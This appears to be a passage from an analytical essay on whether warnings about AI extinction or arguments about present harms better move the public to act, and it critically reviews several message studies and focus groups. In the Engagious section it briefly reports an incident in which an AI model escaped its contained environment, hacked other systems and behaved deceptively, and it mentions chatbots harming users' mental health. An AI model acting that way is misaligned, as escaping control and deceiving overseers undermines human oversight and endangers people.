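The lab described the ranking in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). According to the article, people mention job losses more often than any other problem when they aren't prompted, yet job losses ranked well below environmental damage. People's stated worries are therefore an unreliable guide to what will move them to act.

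More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence of action than a stated intention, although signing takes little effort. But the figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than others. Many participants might also have signed without reading any of the arguments.

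In the trial, reading about AI-enabled warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction itself did. People may have found it easier to picture AI killing on a large scale through warfare, which is more familiar. If so, the extinction message may have scored low partly because of how the lab presented the danger.

Social Change Lab had some stake in the subject. It named the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders in a proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. According to the Waging Nonviolence article, over a third of the fund's grants in 2026 have gone to campaigns about data centers and AI. Preregistration makes it harder to adjust an analysis to please a funder, but the lab still chose the eleven arguments, and a well-written text about water use could outperform a poorly written one about extinction.

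### Why a score of 14 isn't evidence of backfire

The top score of 100 suggests that Social Change Lab scaled the index to the most effective argument. To interpret the extinction argument's 14, we also need to know what 0 means. If 0 is the willingness to act of people who read nothing, the extinction argument increased willingness about a seventh as much as the environmental one did. If the lab set 0 at some other level, we can't tell from the score whether the extinction argument helped or did harm.

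Suppose an index is based only on petition signing, with a signing rate of 23% scored as 0 and a rate of 30% scored as 100. An argument after which 24% of people sign would score 14, because 24% is one-seventh of the way from 23% to 30%. Its actual effect depends on how many people would have signed without reading anything:

| Invented example | Signed after reading nothing | Signed after extinction argument | Index score | Effect of extinction argument |
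|---|---|---|---|---|
| It helps | 20% | 24% | 14 | +4 points |
| It does nothing | 24% | 24% | 14 | 0 |
| It backfires | 27% | 24% | 14 | −3 points |

Distinguishing these cases would require a comparison group that read no argument about AI, and the Waging Nonviolence article doesn't mention one. The published ranking is therefore evidence that the extinction argument was less effective than the other ten, but not that campaigners would have done better to say nothing.

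An index can also make small differences look large. If each person read one argument and the groups were equal in size, about 315 people read each argument. If all eleven arguments were equally effective and 26% of people signed the petition, chance alone would still put the highest and lowest signing rates about 8 percentage points apart on average, and rescaling could turn that gap into scores of 100 and 14. The lab's wider measure of willingness to act may be less noisy than petition signing, but a gap of 86 index points is still hard to interpret without knowing how many more people acted.

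### Americans picked extinction messages least often

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans 15 questions each. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and people picked the most and least compelling.

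This method, called *maximum difference scaling*, forces people to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they could give all 18 top marks. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

The method can't detect backfire, because every question has one winner and one loser. One theme would come first and another last whether all 18 messages made people eager to act or all 18 put them off. The researchers had no control group and didn't measure anyone's willingness to act before and after seeing the messages.

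People also had to judge which messages would move them, and they may not be good at this. In the AI Impacts survey, an argument about AI and music was among the highest rated but among the least effective at raising p(doom).

According to the abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the detailed results are less uniform. It ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could have a large effect on its result. Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt reality pulled down the whole mental health theme. Without it, people picked the mental health messages as most and least compelling about equally often.

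Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, even though such weapons could also kill people on a huge scale. Social Change Lab's warfare result is consistent with this. People may care about catastrophe but be unconvinced by the more abstract ways it could happen.

Among present harms, jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British trial. Extinction came last in both studies, even though they used different methods in different countries. Typical extinction messages are therefore fairly likely to be less motivating than typical messages about present harms, at least among people who have not yet heard of a real incident.

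### The explanations go beyond what the test measured

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail:

- People avoid reminders of their own death, and may defend themselves by rejecting the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself seems unrealistic.
- People engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

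The message test didn't measure any of these explanations. To test the first, researchers could remind a random half of participants of death and see whether that half rejected an extinction argument more often. To test the second, they could explain exponential growth beforehand. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

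Only the first explanation clearly predicts backfire, since people who feel threatened might cling more firmly to their existing views. The randomized evidence from Oxford doesn't fit this prediction well. The frightening article reduced the share of people who gave existential risk the lowest rating to about a third of its level in the control group. If fear of death had made most skeptics more dismissive, that share should have grown.

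The paper also uses Google searches to argue that extinction warnings have not mobilized the public. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose alongside news about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. This fits the idea that a concrete tragedy moves people more than an abstract warning. But a search isn't a political act, and several news stories could have contributed to the rise.

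Fear of nuclear weapons produced a mass movement, which seems to count against the theory. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people had seen Hiroshima and Nagasaki destroyed, and that millions remembered the bombing of other cities in the Second World War. On this account, extinction warnings can work once people have seen something like the danger.

Two of the four researchers worked at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI's risks, one at the campaign agency Blue State, and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take catastrophic risk seriously and want laws to reduce it, so they had no obvious reason to make extinction messages look bad. But they had a professional interest in finding that careful message design matters.

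### Real incidents may make the danger easier to believe

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 give some support to the idea that people need an example. In July, Engagious told participants they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

In August the company replaced those warnings with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. In this account, an OpenAI model escaped the restricted environment meant to contain it, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that participants no longer saw catastrophic risks as implausible fearmongering.

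The groups were small, and Engagious didn't randomize who heard which version. It also changed other parts of the script, replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanizing, and acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the result. Even so, the result suggests that the earlier message tests could be out of date, since both were run before the incident became widely known.

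In Social Change Lab's trial, anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. But the lab didn't randomly assign people to feel angry, and people who already distrusted AI companies may have been both angrier and more willing to sign. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media*, an analysis of nearly 1.3 million posts linking to 24,785 petitions, found that outrage predicted how widely posts spread but not how many signatures the petitions received. Making people angry about extinction might therefore get a campaign more attention without getting it more supporters.

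Environmental arguments may also have an advantage because people can see what to do. In a Gallup poll cited by Waging Nonviolence, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. A data center needs planning permission and water, so residents can attend a meeting and object, while someone persuaded that AI might end humanity has no such meeting to attend. In the Oxford experiment, people who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, which also fits this explanation.

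### The FrameWorks experiments didn't test extinction

The FrameWorks Institute, a think tank that studies how to communicate about social issues, advises advocates to move away from narratives of "inevitable harms", but its experiments did not test extinction warnings. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 Americans, which the institute says it ran between July 2022 and March 2023. The experiments tested texts that explained what AI is, how biased data produce biased results, and who should be responsible for preventing harm.

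The experiments included a control group that read nothing, so they could have detected backfire in messages about bias. One result may also matter for extinction arguments. Two texts explained that people choose the data, design the system and interpret its results. Agreement that AI doesn't need humans to function fell by about 4% with one text and 6% with the other, though only one of these reductions was statistically significant.

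Someone who has just learned from a text like this that humans are involved at every stage may find it harder to imagine AI escaping human control. Campaigners who follow the FrameWorks Institute's advice on bias could therefore be making the extinction argument less believable without meaning to. This is only a possibility, because the institute didn't ask about it.

### Should advocates lead with extinction or with present harms?

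Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should start with jobs, children and relationships. Politicians respond to problems that voters care about, and most voters rank AI low among their concerns. When the public isn't paying attention, companies and their lobbyists have more influence over policy. A movement against present harms could also reduce catastrophic risks by winning legal requirements such as testing before release, independent audits and liability for damage. The researchers compare such a movement to environmentalism, which brought together people worried about air quality, wildlife and energy.

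They also admit that such a movement might settle for much less. Public anger about chatbots and suicide could end in age limits and content warnings, which would do almost nothing to stop AI from escaping human control. This risk is one of the better reasons to lead with extinction. People who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence may need the public to know why, because voters angry about electricity bills could be satisfied with cheaper electricity. Those voters might also support restrictions on useful and fairly harmless kinds of AI.

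Some advocates don't judge a message by how many people it mobilizes. ControlAI, a British campaign group, persuaded more than 100 members of the UK Parliament from several parties to publicly support AI safety measures, arguing mainly from extinction risk. A lawmaker has more time than a survey participant to hear the argument and ask questions, and changing one lawmaker's mind may matter more than collecting thousands of signatures. We can't tell from that total how many members would have supported a campaign about present harms. But neither message test included lawmakers, so the tests can't show that ControlAI chose the wrong approach.

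Others argue that advocates should be honest about what worries them. Nate Soares has urged people who believe AI could kill everyone to say so plainly, including to politicians. If advocates talk about water use when their real worry is extinction, people may trust them less once they find out. But this objection doesn't apply to advocates who care about both issues, or who mention extinction later in the conversation.

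Comparing turnout between campaigns doesn't settle whether extinction messages move people to act. In February 2026, about 300 people attended a London protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, and the organizers called it their largest yet. In the same period, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town. But attending a protest takes much more effort than signing a petition, and the campaigns were in different countries and made different demands.

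The best message may depend on the policy. Engagious found that participants supported six interventions, including government testing and a way to switch systems off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Advocates of those measures may not need to persuade anyone about extinction. Frightening messages may help more with stronger measures. In the Oxford experiment, the frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other two articles did, and people who felt more hopeful were less likely to support a pause.

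Advocates can also combine arguments about present harms and extinction. The script that worked best for Engagious began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described the Hugging Face incident, and then raised the possibility of catastrophe. Nobody has randomized the order, so we don't know whether starting with present harms makes the extinction argument more persuasive, or whether the incident would have worked as well alone.
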